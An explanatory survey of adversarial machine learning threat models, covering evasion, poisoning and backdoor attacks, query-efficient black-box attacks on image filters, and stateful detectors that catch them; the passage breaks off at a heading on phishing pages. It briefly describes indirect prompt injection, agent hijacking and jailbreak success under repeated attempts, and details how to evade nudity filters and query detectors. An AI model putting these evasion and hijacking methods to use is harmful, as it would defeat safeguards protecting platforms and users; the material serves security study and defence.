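# What access and resources an attacker needs to subvert a machine-learning system

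## What a threat model specifies

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that make learning systems fail, and of ways to build systems that withstand them. The field grew out of computer security. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could disguise junk mail to get past the simple statistical filters of the day, and in 2006 others corrupted the training data of a program that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to compute small changes to an input that flip a neural network's answer. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and count more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

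The attacks in those papers have very different requirements. Some require a full copy of the model, while others require only an ordinary user account and some time. A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of any defence, because without one nobody can properly test whether the defence works. No defence could withstand an attacker with unlimited powers, who could simply overwrite the model.

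### Stages, goals and capabilities

A learning system goes through two stages. In training, a program adjusts the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, until the model's outputs match the answers attached to a large set of examples. In inference, also called deployment, the model processes new inputs, usually with its parameters fixed. For example, engineers at a photo-sharing site might build a filter for nude images by labelling photos "allowed" or "blocked" and training a classifier on them. The classifier then checks every new upload. An attacker who wants to post a forbidden photo can interfere with training by corrupting the examples, or with inference by disguising the photo before uploading it.

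Security engineers sort attackers' goals by the property the attack violates. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong answers that suit the attacker, an attack on availability makes it slow or useless for everybody, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative systems, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting the model to produce what its owner has tried to prevent.

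Their list of capabilities for predictive systems such as the photo filter has six entries:

- **Training-data control.** The attacker inserts or alters some of the examples.
- **Model control.** The attacker changes the parameters, for instance by sending false updates to a model that many parties train together.
- **Testing-data control.** The attacker alters the inputs that reach the finished model.
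- **Source-code control.** The attacker changes the training program or one of the libraries it uses, which are often open source.
- **Query access.** The attacker sends inputs to the model and receives its predictions, either bare labels or confidence scores.
- **Label limit.** The attacker supplies training examples but somebody else labels them.

Unlike the other entries, which are capabilities, the label limit restricts the attacker. This restriction is common. For example, a malware author can submit a file to a public threat-intelligence service, but antivirus engines label it as malicious or benign. Poisoning under this restriction is called "clean-label" poisoning.

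For generative AI, the list shrinks to four. Training-data control, query access and model control carry over, and model control now includes fine-tuning (further training) through a public interface or on openly released parameters. The fourth, resource control, is new and means that the attacker can edit a document or web page that the model will take in at run time. The attacker never needs to contact the model. Indirect prompt injection works this way because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text planted in a document can act as a command.

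A threat model also needs a budget, which may limit queries, poisoned items, computing power or money. Without one, query access might mean ten answers a day or ten million, and control of training data might mean one photo or a tenth of the collection.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors in symbols

Evasion happens at inference. Write x for an input, such as a photo stored as a list of pixel values, y for its correct label, and f for the finished model, so that f(x) is the model's output. The loss L(f(x), y) is a number that is small when the output agrees with y and large when it does not. Write x′ for the altered input, d(x, x′) for the distance between the two versions, and ε for the largest distance the threat model allows. The attacker's problem is then:

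maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

For images, d is often the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε limits how much each value can change. Averaging the maximum over many inputs gives a measure of the model's worst-case robustness. Computing that maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, so researchers approximate it with the best attack they have. If that attack fails, a better one may still succeed.

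The size limit is partly a convenience. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited" but defend it because it is well defined and because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under the looser conditions of the real world. Those conditions vary widely. A malware author may change a file as much as they like if it still does its damage, and a user who wants to get a photo past a filter can crop it or add a border as long as people still recognise what it shows.

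Poisoning happens at training, and its mathematics has two levels, because the attacker chooses data and the victim then trains on it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, give a common form for such attacks. In slightly simplified notation, let T be the clean training set and θ the model's parameters. Let δ stand for the attacker's manipulations, Δ for the set of manipulations open to them, and T_p(δ) for the poisoned items that result. V is a set of clean examples, held apart from training, on which the attacker wants errors. The problem reads:

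maximise L(V, θ*) over δ in Δ, where θ* minimises L_train(T ∪ T_p(δ), θ) over θ

Here L_train is the loss that the victim's training program minimises, ∪ means that the victim pools the clean and poisoned items, and L(V, θ*) is the resulting model's loss on V. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training run, and the outer problem is the attacker's search for data that will make that run go wrong. Each candidate δ leads to a different trained model, so an exact search would require training repeatedly. Even the simplest variant, in which the attacker only chooses which labels to flip, is NP-hard to solve optimally, meaning that nobody knows an efficient exact method. Attackers use approximations instead, or skip the optimisation and stamp a fixed pattern on some examples, which takes less computing but may work less well and be easier to spot.

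A stamped pattern is the usual way to plant a backdoor. Let τ be the trigger, c the label the attacker has chosen, and x ⊕ τ the input x with the trigger added. The attacker wants training to produce a model with two properties at once:

f(x) = y for ordinary inputs, and f(x ⊕ τ) = c for inputs that carry the trigger

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger τ and bear the target label c, and the model learns to associate the two. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test inputs, since someone must later present the trigger. Cinà and colleagues consider a contractor who trains a model for a client. The client will check the model's accuracy before accepting it, which would expose general sabotage but not a backdoor, because a backdoored model stays accurate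 on ordinary inputs.

"Targeted" means different things in evasion and poisoning. An untargeted evasion attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted one needs a particular wrong label c, and so minimises L(f(x′), c) instead of maximising the loss on y. In poisoning, the word describes the victims. Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors only on a few chosen inputs, while indiscriminate poisoning degrades the model overall. Cinà and colleagues call the choice of wrong label "error specificity" and the choice of victims "attack specificity". In a two-label photo filter, a forbidden photo has only one possible wrong label, so the attacker has no wrong label to choose.

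### Why researchers assume the attacker knows everything

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, architecture, training data and any defences. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it but may be able to send queries. A gray-box attacker is anywhere between the two, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" level for an attacker with neither knowledge of the system nor direct access to it.

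The parameters are valuable because they let the attacker compute a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. Without them, the attacker must either estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, as query-based attacks on image classifiers do, or build a surrogate model and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the real one.

Most academic evaluations of robustness assume that the attacker has the model's parameters, though few real attackers of commercial models do. Part of the reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since 1883 and which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A cryptographic key meets both conditions, as does random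 noise drawn afresh for each input. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by comparing the observed output with the expected one, then subtract it.

The other reason is that a defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a weaker one, while a defence that holds against a weaker attacker may not hold against a white-box one. A white-box attacker also knows the defence, so a proper white-box test is an adaptive attack, designed to defeat that specific defence. Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a "bare-minimum" that is very little evidence of how the defence will perform against later attacks.

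The white-box assumption ignores the resources needed to steal a model and how many people could do it. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) raise this objection in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, pointing out that most security products rely on proprietary models and that overestimating the attacker in tests misrepresents the threat to real applications. Carlini and colleagues disagree with them less than it seems, since they accept that a spam filter facing outsiders calls for a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. A white-box result shows whether a vulnerability exists, but not how many people can exploit it or whether real fraudsters behave like any of these threat models.

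### Describing partial access

"Gray-box" covers too much to be useful by itself. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture and private training data, which examines some features anyone can work out, such as the system calls a program makes, and others that the vendor keeps to itself, such as a file's reputation score. Their FAIL framework breaks an attacker's position into four parts:

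- **Features:** which of the input's measured properties the attacker knows about.
- **Algorithms:** how much the attacker knows of the learning method and the resulting model.
- **Instances:** which training examples the attacker has, or can imitate.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can actually change.

A threat model also specifies what counts as success, which defences the attack must get past, and how many queries or poisoned items the attacker can use.

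To see how much each part matters, the researchers tested a known evasion attack on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. They then cropped the attacker's copies of the images, hiding 32% of the pixels. The attack succeeded 67% of the time on a surrogate trained on the cropped images, but only 3% of the time on the real model. With a surrogate that had one layer too few, the attack succeeded 99% of the time in the attacker's own tests and 10% of the time against the real model. An attacker without query access could not have discovered these gaps before attacking.

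This was one attack on one small network, so the drop may be larger or smaller in modern systems. Limited knowledge also hurt some attacks less than others. The team's own poisoning method, tested on a different set of images, still succeeded more than 60% of the time with 39% of the pixels hidden.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer scheme for attackers who reach a large model through a provider's service, as most people now do. It describes an attacker by a triple (Q, D, P). Q is the query budget, the total number of calls to the model. D is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has available to send. P is the interface profile, which covers what the provider lets a customer put in, how it processes the reply, and what it gives back, such as plain text or text with each word's probability.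 Q and D differ because an attacker may send the same prompt several times, and good new prompts can be harder to obtain than extra calls.

They devised the triple for distillation, in which an attacker copies a model's abilities by training a "student" model on its answers. Their test case was a defence that distorts the answers so that a student learns badly from them. Its designers had tested it against an attacker who sent each of 5,231 school mathematics problems once (Q = D) and trained on the unedited answers. Against that attacker, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40%. Changing only the assumed attacker made the same defence much less effective. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers recovered much of the lost accuracy, and doubling the query budget recovered nearly all of it at the defence's milder settings. An interface that let the attacker supply the first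 word of each answer added about five percentage points more.

The triple fits evasion well. Q counts queries, D counts the distinct photos an attacker can start from, and P records whether the service returns a score or only a decision. It suits poisoning less well, because a person who plants training data may never send a query. Libon and colleagues also leave out all computing on the attacker's own machines, reasoning that the provider cannot control it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* treats computational effort as part of an attacker's capability, which is the safer choice when finding the attack takes a lot of computing.

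### Four attackers and one photo filter

Suppose the photo-sharing site also sells its filter to other companies through an API, a programming interface that accepts a photo and returns a score. The site retrains the filter every month, partly on photos that users upload and its own staff label. Four people want forbidden photos to get through the filter.

| Attacker | Stage | Knowledge | Can do | Scarcest resource |
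|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with a copy of the model | Inference | White-box | Compute gradients, test without limit, upload | Access to the files |
| API customer | Inference | Black-box, with scores | Send photos and compare scores, upload | Paid queries |
| Ordinary uploader | Inference | Black-box, verdict only | Upload and see what stays up | Accounts |
| Contributor of training data | Training | Little or none | Add photos, without labelling them | Share of the training set |

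The insider can solve the evasion problem almost as written above, at home and unobserved, and needs to upload only once. An insider who can also edit the parameters or the training code has model control or source-code control and could install a backdoor instead. That is a much more serious breach and belongs in a separate threat model.

The API customer doesn't know how the filter works internally but receives a score for each photo. If the score falls from 0.97 to 0.95 after a small edit, the customer can tell that the edit helped. Rounding the score or returning only a verdict would remove that signal without making the filter less accurate. Either change would alter P in the triple and leave Q and D the same.

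An ordinary uploader learns only whether the photo appears, which is one bit of information per attempt, and every failure is a forbidden upload under a real account. The FAIL questions bring out a further handicap if the site's decision also depends on the account's age and past complaints about it. The uploader may not know about these features and cannot quickly change them, so a disguise that works on the pixels alone may still fail.

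The contributor can alter the filter without access to the finished version, but cannot see the model or choose the labels. Staff will label nude photos "blocked", and training on those improves the filter. The contributor therefore has to find photos that staff will honestly label "allowed" but that change how the model classifies other pictures. To use a backdoor, the contributor must also upload a photo containing the trigger after the next retraining, which requires the uploader's capability. The filter could be robust against any one of these four people without being robust against the others.

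### What repeated attempts buy

Attackers can usually try more than once. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 - p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^k, and therefore

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 - (1 - p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. With three hundred attempts, it is 95%. If the site closes an account after five blocked photos, the ordinary uploader's chance depends on how many accounts they have. One account gives a 5% chance of success, and twenty give 63%.

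Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. This is a good reason for testers to search for failures deliberately instead of relying on random trials.

The assumption that attempts are independent is false for many classifiers. A classifier without randomness labels the same photo the same way every time, so uploading one file a hundred times is no better than uploading it once, and uploading a hundred near-identical variants may not be much better. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can fail once and succeed later.

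Even then, a single success probability p rarely describes every target. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, reports tests on an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. Testers tried to make the agent perform five malicious tasks by hiding instructions in the material it processed. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of 25 straight failures would be less than one in a billion. But the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, and repeated attempts help little on a task that almost never succeeds.

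Suppose half the targets each have a 2% chance of breaking per attempt and the other half never break. The average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts now break 43% of the targets instead of 63%, and no number of attempts will break more than half.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out the general rule. For each single target, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Averaged over many targets, the negative logarithm of the success rate often follows a power law, a·k^(-b), where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Once most targets have been broken, this quantity is close to the share that remain unbroken. Halving that share takes twice as many attempts if b is 1, and four times as many if b is 0.5. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the power law appears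 if and only if the density of the targets' single-attempt success probabilities, p, is proportional to p^(b-1) near zero. A minority of targets that are very hard to break therefore slows the whole average. Attempts to jailbreak several leading models of the time, using 159 harmful requests, fitted this account. So did an exception, a small Llama 3 model. Every request eventually succeeded against it, leaving no group of very hard targets, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

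The probability can also change during an attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. People designed these attempts, and anyone who studies a failure can improve the next attempt, which raises p. The defender can study failures too. If the photo site's staff notice forty odd-looking borders in one afternoon, they may block the pattern, and the remaining sixty attempts would then have almost no chance of working.

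## Attacking image classifiers without seeing inside them

Researchers have attacked image classifiers at every level of access, from a full copy of the model down to one label per query. Their results show roughly how many queries an attacker needs to make up for each piece of missing information.

### With the model in hand

A white-box attacker gets the gradient from backpropagation, the procedure that training also uses. One forward pass through the network computes the output, and one backward pass computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, then takes a single step:

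x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input. The attack raises each pixel value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient at each step.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, counted the passes that several attacks needed against ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image, while a more thorough attack by Carlini and Wagner needed 16,000 of each. The attacker runs these passes on their own machine, so the victim can't count them or charge for them.

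### Scores without the weights

An attacker who can only send images and read the probability of each class can't use backpropagation, but can estimate the gradient with finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly and queries the model, lowers it and queries again, then divides the change in score by the difference between the two values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a single gradient takes about 301,000 queries. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated that a network that takes larger images would need 536,406 queries for each gradient step, which an attack may have to repeat hundreds of times. They avoided this by updating a few pixels at a time, starting with the most important ones.

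Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead. They drew a random direction u, which is a list of random numbers with one entry per pixel value, and queried the model at x + σu and x - σu, where σ is a small step. The difference between the two scores measures the slope along u. With n such directions, the estimated gradient is:

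ĝ = (1/2σn) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) - F(x - σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

F is the probability of the label the attacker wants. The sum gives positive weight to directions that raise F and negative weight to those that lower it, and the random parts tend to cancel.

With few directions, the estimate is very poor. The cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient is roughly √(n/d), where n is the number of directions, d is the number of pixel values, and a cosine of 1 would mean perfect agreement. On the larger images, 25 directions give about 0.01. The method still works because the attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient. Any direction that leads uphill more often than not is enough, and hundreds of bad steps take far fewer queries than one perfect step. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step and a median of 11,550 per image. That is enough for 231 steps, and about 2% of the queries needed to compute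 one gradient by finite differences.

They then ran versions of the attack with less and less information. Each had to make an ImageNet classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label while changing no pixel value by more than 5% of the brightness range. The last column gives the cost at $2.40 per thousand queries, the price charged at the time by Clarifai, an image-recognition company.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
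|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

In the second row, the attacker can't start from the original picture, because the classifier's output doesn't include the wanted label and so gives no score to raise. The attack starts from a picture of the wanted class and gradually blends in the original while keeping the wanted label on top. In the third row, the attack has to construct a score by adding random noise to 50 copies of the candidate image and counting how many keep the wanted label. Each score takes 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for nearly all of the last increase in the number of queries.

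The second version also worked on Google's commercial Cloud Vision service, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that were not probabilities. The service labelled a photograph of skiers "dog" after a perturbation twice as large as those in the laboratory tests. This was a single demonstration image, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

### Only the top label

Noise sampling uses labels inefficiently. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack searches along the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the model's label changes. It starts with an image that the model labels differently from the original, such as pure noise or a picture from another class. At each step it moves sideways at random, keeping its distance from the original, and then slightly towards the original. It keeps the move if the label still differs from the original's and otherwise goes back.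 About half the sideways moves should succeed close to a smooth boundary, so the attack shortens its steps when far fewer do.

Against ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries before it stopped improving. It spent much of that total shrinking a perturbation that people could no longer see. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries turned a picture of a Dalmatian into one that people would recognise as a tiger cat but the network still classified as a Dalmatian.

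*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the moves that the Boundary Attack discards. Starting from an image on the boundary, it tests many small random steps and adds up their directions, with a plus sign for those that give the wrong label and a minus sign for those that don't. This is the random-direction estimator again, with a yes or no in place of a score. It works only near the boundary, because elsewhere every step gives the same answer. The attack jumps in the estimated direction, then returns to the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval between an image that fools the model and the original.

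*RayS* (Chen, 2020) attacks a classifier without estimating gradients. It changes every pixel value by the same amount and searches only over which values to raise and which to lower. It flips the signs of these changes in large blocks, keeps a flip if the decision boundary is closer in the new direction, and then moves on to smaller blocks. Starting with large blocks speeds up the search because neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign.

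In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) ran all three against ResNet-50 and counted any wrong label as success. They recorded how many queries it took to reduce the median perturbation to a fixed size.

| Attack | Perturbation size reached | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean distance of 10 | 4,555 |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean distance of 10 | 1,752 |
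| HopSkipJump | Largest change of 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS | Largest change of 8/255 | 328 |

A Euclidean distance of 10, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 2.6% of the brightness range. The two distance measures are different, so RayS's 328 queries should be compared only with the 3,591 above it. The Boundary Attack's figure is about 260 times lower than the 1.2 million queries that Brendel and colleagues reported because the attack could stop sooner, so a query count is hard to interpret without its perturbation size.

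The newest of these attacks, DPAttack, needs only tens of queries for many images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, noticed that earlier methods focused on the search and chose its starting point almost arbitrarily. DPAttack measures how much each scale of pattern in the photograph, from broad shading to fine texture, varies from one block of pixels to the next. Networks tend to be most sensitive to the scales that vary most, so DPAttack weights the scales in its starting noise by how much they vary, which takes no queries. It then flips signs as RayS does, but keeps together the runs of pixels that began with the same sign.

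These are the success rates on ResNet-50 with changes of up to 5% of the brightness range. ADBA is the strongest earlier method in the comparison. It saves queries by testing two directions at the same distance without finding the exact boundary in either (*ADBA*, 2024).

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
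| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |

The HopSkipJump column is hard to reconcile with the results of Debenedetti and colleagues, who got half their images to a smaller perturbation within 3,600 queries. Here the attack had succeeded on only 21% of images after 5,000. The two teams' RayS figures agree much better, so the comparison with RayS and ADBA is more reliable. Most of DPAttack's lead comes early, because it starts from a better direction. Before any refinement, the median change needed to fool the network was 0.069 of the brightness range along DPAttack's first direction and 0.339 along ADBA's, so DPAttack starts close to the 0.05 limit. It saves hundreds of queries to this network by using general knowledge about photographs and networks, which anyone can have.

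Adversarial training, or training the model on attacked images, still makes a large difference. Against an ImageNet network trained this way, DPAttack succeeded 48.5% of the time within 1,000 queries. It did better against four commercial image-labelling services, where it changed the top label for 75% to 100% of images at the same 5% limit, with a median of 21 to 23 queries. But in an untargeted attack any new top label counts, and a service with thousands of labels may have several good ones for the same picture. Google's service had both "ski" and "skiing" for the picture of the skiers. Getting a forbidden photo past a filter is harder because the attack has to cross one particular boundary.

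An attacker who wants a particular wrong label usually needs more than queries. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack that uses only the victim model's top labels, assumes the attacker has at least one image that the model already puts in the wanted class. Such an image is easy to find for "dog", but finding one for a specific employee in a building's face-recognition entry system might be the hardest part of the attack.

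### Surrogates and transfer

A surrogate lets the attacker go back to gradients. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the first demonstration against remotely hosted models whose design and training data were unknown to the attacker. The method has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of realistic inputs, about 100 to 150 images.
2. Query the target for their labels.
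3. Train a surrogate on the labelled images.
4. Compute the directions in which the surrogate's answer changes fastest, and make a new image by moving each old one a little that way.
5. Query the target for the new labels and train again.

Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Random noise did not work as a source of new images, because the surrogate learns little from it about where the target's boundaries lie among realistic pictures.

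The first target was a network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models automatically from customers' data. It misclassified 84.24% of the attack images. When the researchers instead started training the surrogate from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the target misclassified 78.72%. This second surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, so a surrogate can classify poorly and still have decision boundaries close enough to the target's for the attack to work. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the attack images after the researchers sent each model 800 queries.

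These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers had trained all three models themselves, through their own accounts, on small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the perturbations were as large as 30% of the brightness range. Amazon's service used logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network, as *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also notes. The experiments show that someone could attack a hosted model using only the labels it returned, but not how well the services' own products would have resisted such an attack.

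The way these attacks use queries has changed less than the number they need. A boundary attack needs new queries for every image, while a surrogate needs them only for its training and can then be used to make many attack images. Papernot and colleagues trained each of their surrogates on 800 queries to Amazon or Google and used each one to make 10,000 attack images, which comes to less than a tenth of a query per image.

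They also found a case where a white-box test underestimated how easily a model could be fooled. They trained a digit classifier on images with small adversarial changes, then attacked it with larger ones. Attacks using the model's own gradients fooled it 10% of the time, while attacks made on a surrogate fooled it 39% of the time. The training had flattened the model's gradients near its training examples without moving the decision boundaries far enough away, and the surrogate had no such flat spots. A white-box attacker could have trained a surrogate too, so knowing less about the model was not an advantage. Training on larger changes cut the surrogate attack's success rate to about 1%.

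Transfer becomes less reliable with detailed photographs and many classes, especially when the attacker needs a particular wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai that combined several ImageNet models as surrogates and never queried the target. Only 18% of its targeted images transferred. Liu and colleagues say surrogate methods still lose much of their effectiveness when the target handles a different kind of image or has a different architecture, such as a transformer when the surrogate is a convolutional network. They say this to explain why DPAttack uses no surrogate, so it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement on current models, but it fits the older results. An attacker with thousands of forbidden photos might accept a low transfer rate and post whatever gets through, but someone with a single photo doesn't have that option.

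### Some queries cost much more than others

All the comparisons so far treat queries as equally expensive. This makes sense for the API customer, who pays a fixed fee. It makes less sense for the ordinary uploader, who can post holiday pictures all day but may lose an account over a handful of blocked ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose a different measure:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

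Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the basic cost of each. Q_flagged is the number of queries the classifier labels as bad, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each of those.

By this measure the standard attacks look poor. Of the queries behind the figures for ResNet-50 above, 84% would have been flagged for the Boundary Attack, 74% for RayS, and 50% to 54% for HopSkipJump. (ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so a query counted as flagged when the network gave the original label.)

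Binary search is one cause of flagged queries. It takes about ten queries to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the interval, and around half of them land on the flagged side. An attacker can instead start on the safe side and move towards the original in small steps until the first flag. This may take 1,000 queries but triggers only one flag. Taking large steps first and then small ones requires at most about 63 queries and triggers at most two flags. This is the same problem as the textbook puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one or two eggs to break.

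With the walking search, RayS needed less than half as many flagged queries but two to three times as many queries in total. For Euclidean distance, a modified version of an older attack called OPT needed 686 flagged queries to HopSkipJump's 953, along with about 1.7 million unflagged ones. OPT had fallen out of use because it measures the full distance to the boundary along every random direction, where HopSkipJump makes a single yes-or-no query. But measuring a distance can take only one flagged query, while about half of HopSkipJump's queries are flagged whatever the attacker does. The best attack therefore depends on how important it is to avoid flagged queries relative to keeping the total number low.

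Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a commercial detector of nude images. Real services accept only 256 brightness levels per colour, which rules out the tiny adjustments that many published attacks rely on, so the perturbations had to be large enough to notice. To reach a median change of 32/255, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the modified version needed 311, with 79 flagged. On these figures, the modified version is better for the attacker if being flagged is at least about as bad as having to make one more query.

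The team estimated the real ratio from published moderation rules. Meta restricted accounts after seven violations but let users upload 1,000 photos to an album, which suggests that a flagged query should count 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a harmless one. At seven flags per account, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. This is an educated guess, since platforms don't publish how their filters work, and the detector under test did not penalise anyone. Still, the number of accounts needed reflects an uploader's practical limits better than the number of queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the approach to any ratio, adjusting both the boundary search and the gradient estimate to minimise the weighted total of queries.

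### Watching the sequence of queries

Besides flagging individual images, a defender can look for the long runs of almost identical images that nearly all these attacks send. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a defence that stores past queries and uses a neural network to measure how similar each new query is to them. It caught the existing attacks easily. The paper also described "query blinding", a general way to attack such defences by disguising the queries so that they look unrelated but their answers remain useful.

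Later detectors had to handle adaptive attacks of this kind. One detector, Blacklight, reduces each image to a set of short fingerprints and raises an alarm when too many match those of recent queries. Liu and colleagues tested it with a limit of 100 queries per image. It detected the six earlier attacks in 95% to 100% of cases, typically within the first dozen queries, and it detected DPAttack in more than three quarters of cases. When the researchers added random noise to each of DPAttack's queries, detection fell to zero. The attack's success rate rose from 24.5% to 43% because Blacklight was no longer cutting it short.

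*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tries to fix this in two ways. Its detector adds a secret random element to the fingerprints, so that an attacker cannot work out which changes will alter them. It also tracks the model's scores over time, because an attack moves them in a pattern that ordinary use does not produce. This second signal lets the detector flag looser resemblances without accusing as many innocent users. The reported false-positive rate is 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector. At 6%, a site with a million ordinary users would still falsely accuse 60,000 of them, so it could hardly close accounts on this evidence alone.

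Sequence detectors and penalties for flagged queries push attackers toward opposite tactics. The walking search gets fewer queries flagged by sending hundreds of nearly identical harmless pictures in a row, which is the pattern a sequence detector looks for. Debenedetti and colleagues left such detectors out of their cost measure. An attacker facing both defences could spread the queries over many accounts, as Papernot and colleagues pointed out early on, but this fails if the site compares pictures across accounts.

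## How phishers and fraudsters evade detectors in practice

The attacks on image classifiers described so far all search methodically, by following a gradient or making many queries. People who make a living from spam and phishing (fake web pages that collect passwords and card numbers) seem to work differently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that these attackers mostly guess, relying on knowledge of their trade and tricks that are often decades old.

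Four of the six authors worked in industry. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Companies don't publish most of their security incidents, so these counts alone are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Stronger evidence comes from case studies of Facebook's spam defences, a commercial phishing detector and an evasion contest.

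### Facebook's four layers

Research papers on spam usually assume a single classifier that reads a post and then allows or blocks it. Facebook had four layers of defence, and a spammer had to get past all of them:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots.
2. The access layer checks whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts.
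3. The activity layer looks at behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and whom it contacts.
4. The application layer examines the content, using classifiers for nudity, hate speech and so on.

Most academic attacks target classifiers like those in the fourth layer. A boundary attack on one of these classifiers would require submitting hundreds of near-identical pictures, and the first layer is meant to stop that kind of traffic.

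The spammer also gets less feedback than the ordinary uploader in the photo-filter example. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer flagged them. The layers share information, so if one rates an account as slightly suspicious, another may lower its posting limit. A separate component decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a puzzle or wait, and the same post can get different responses on different days. Apruzzese and colleagues call such a system "invisible" to the people it acts on.

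This case study describes a design and doesn't measure how many spammers each layer stops. The layers are also less independent than they look. Someone who posts by hand from a long-standing personal account may pass the first three without trying, leaving only the content classifier to beat. When one of the paper's reviewers raised this point, the authors replied that a single spam post earns almost nothing, so professionals have to post in bulk, which makes them look unlike ordinary users.

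### A hundred phishing pages

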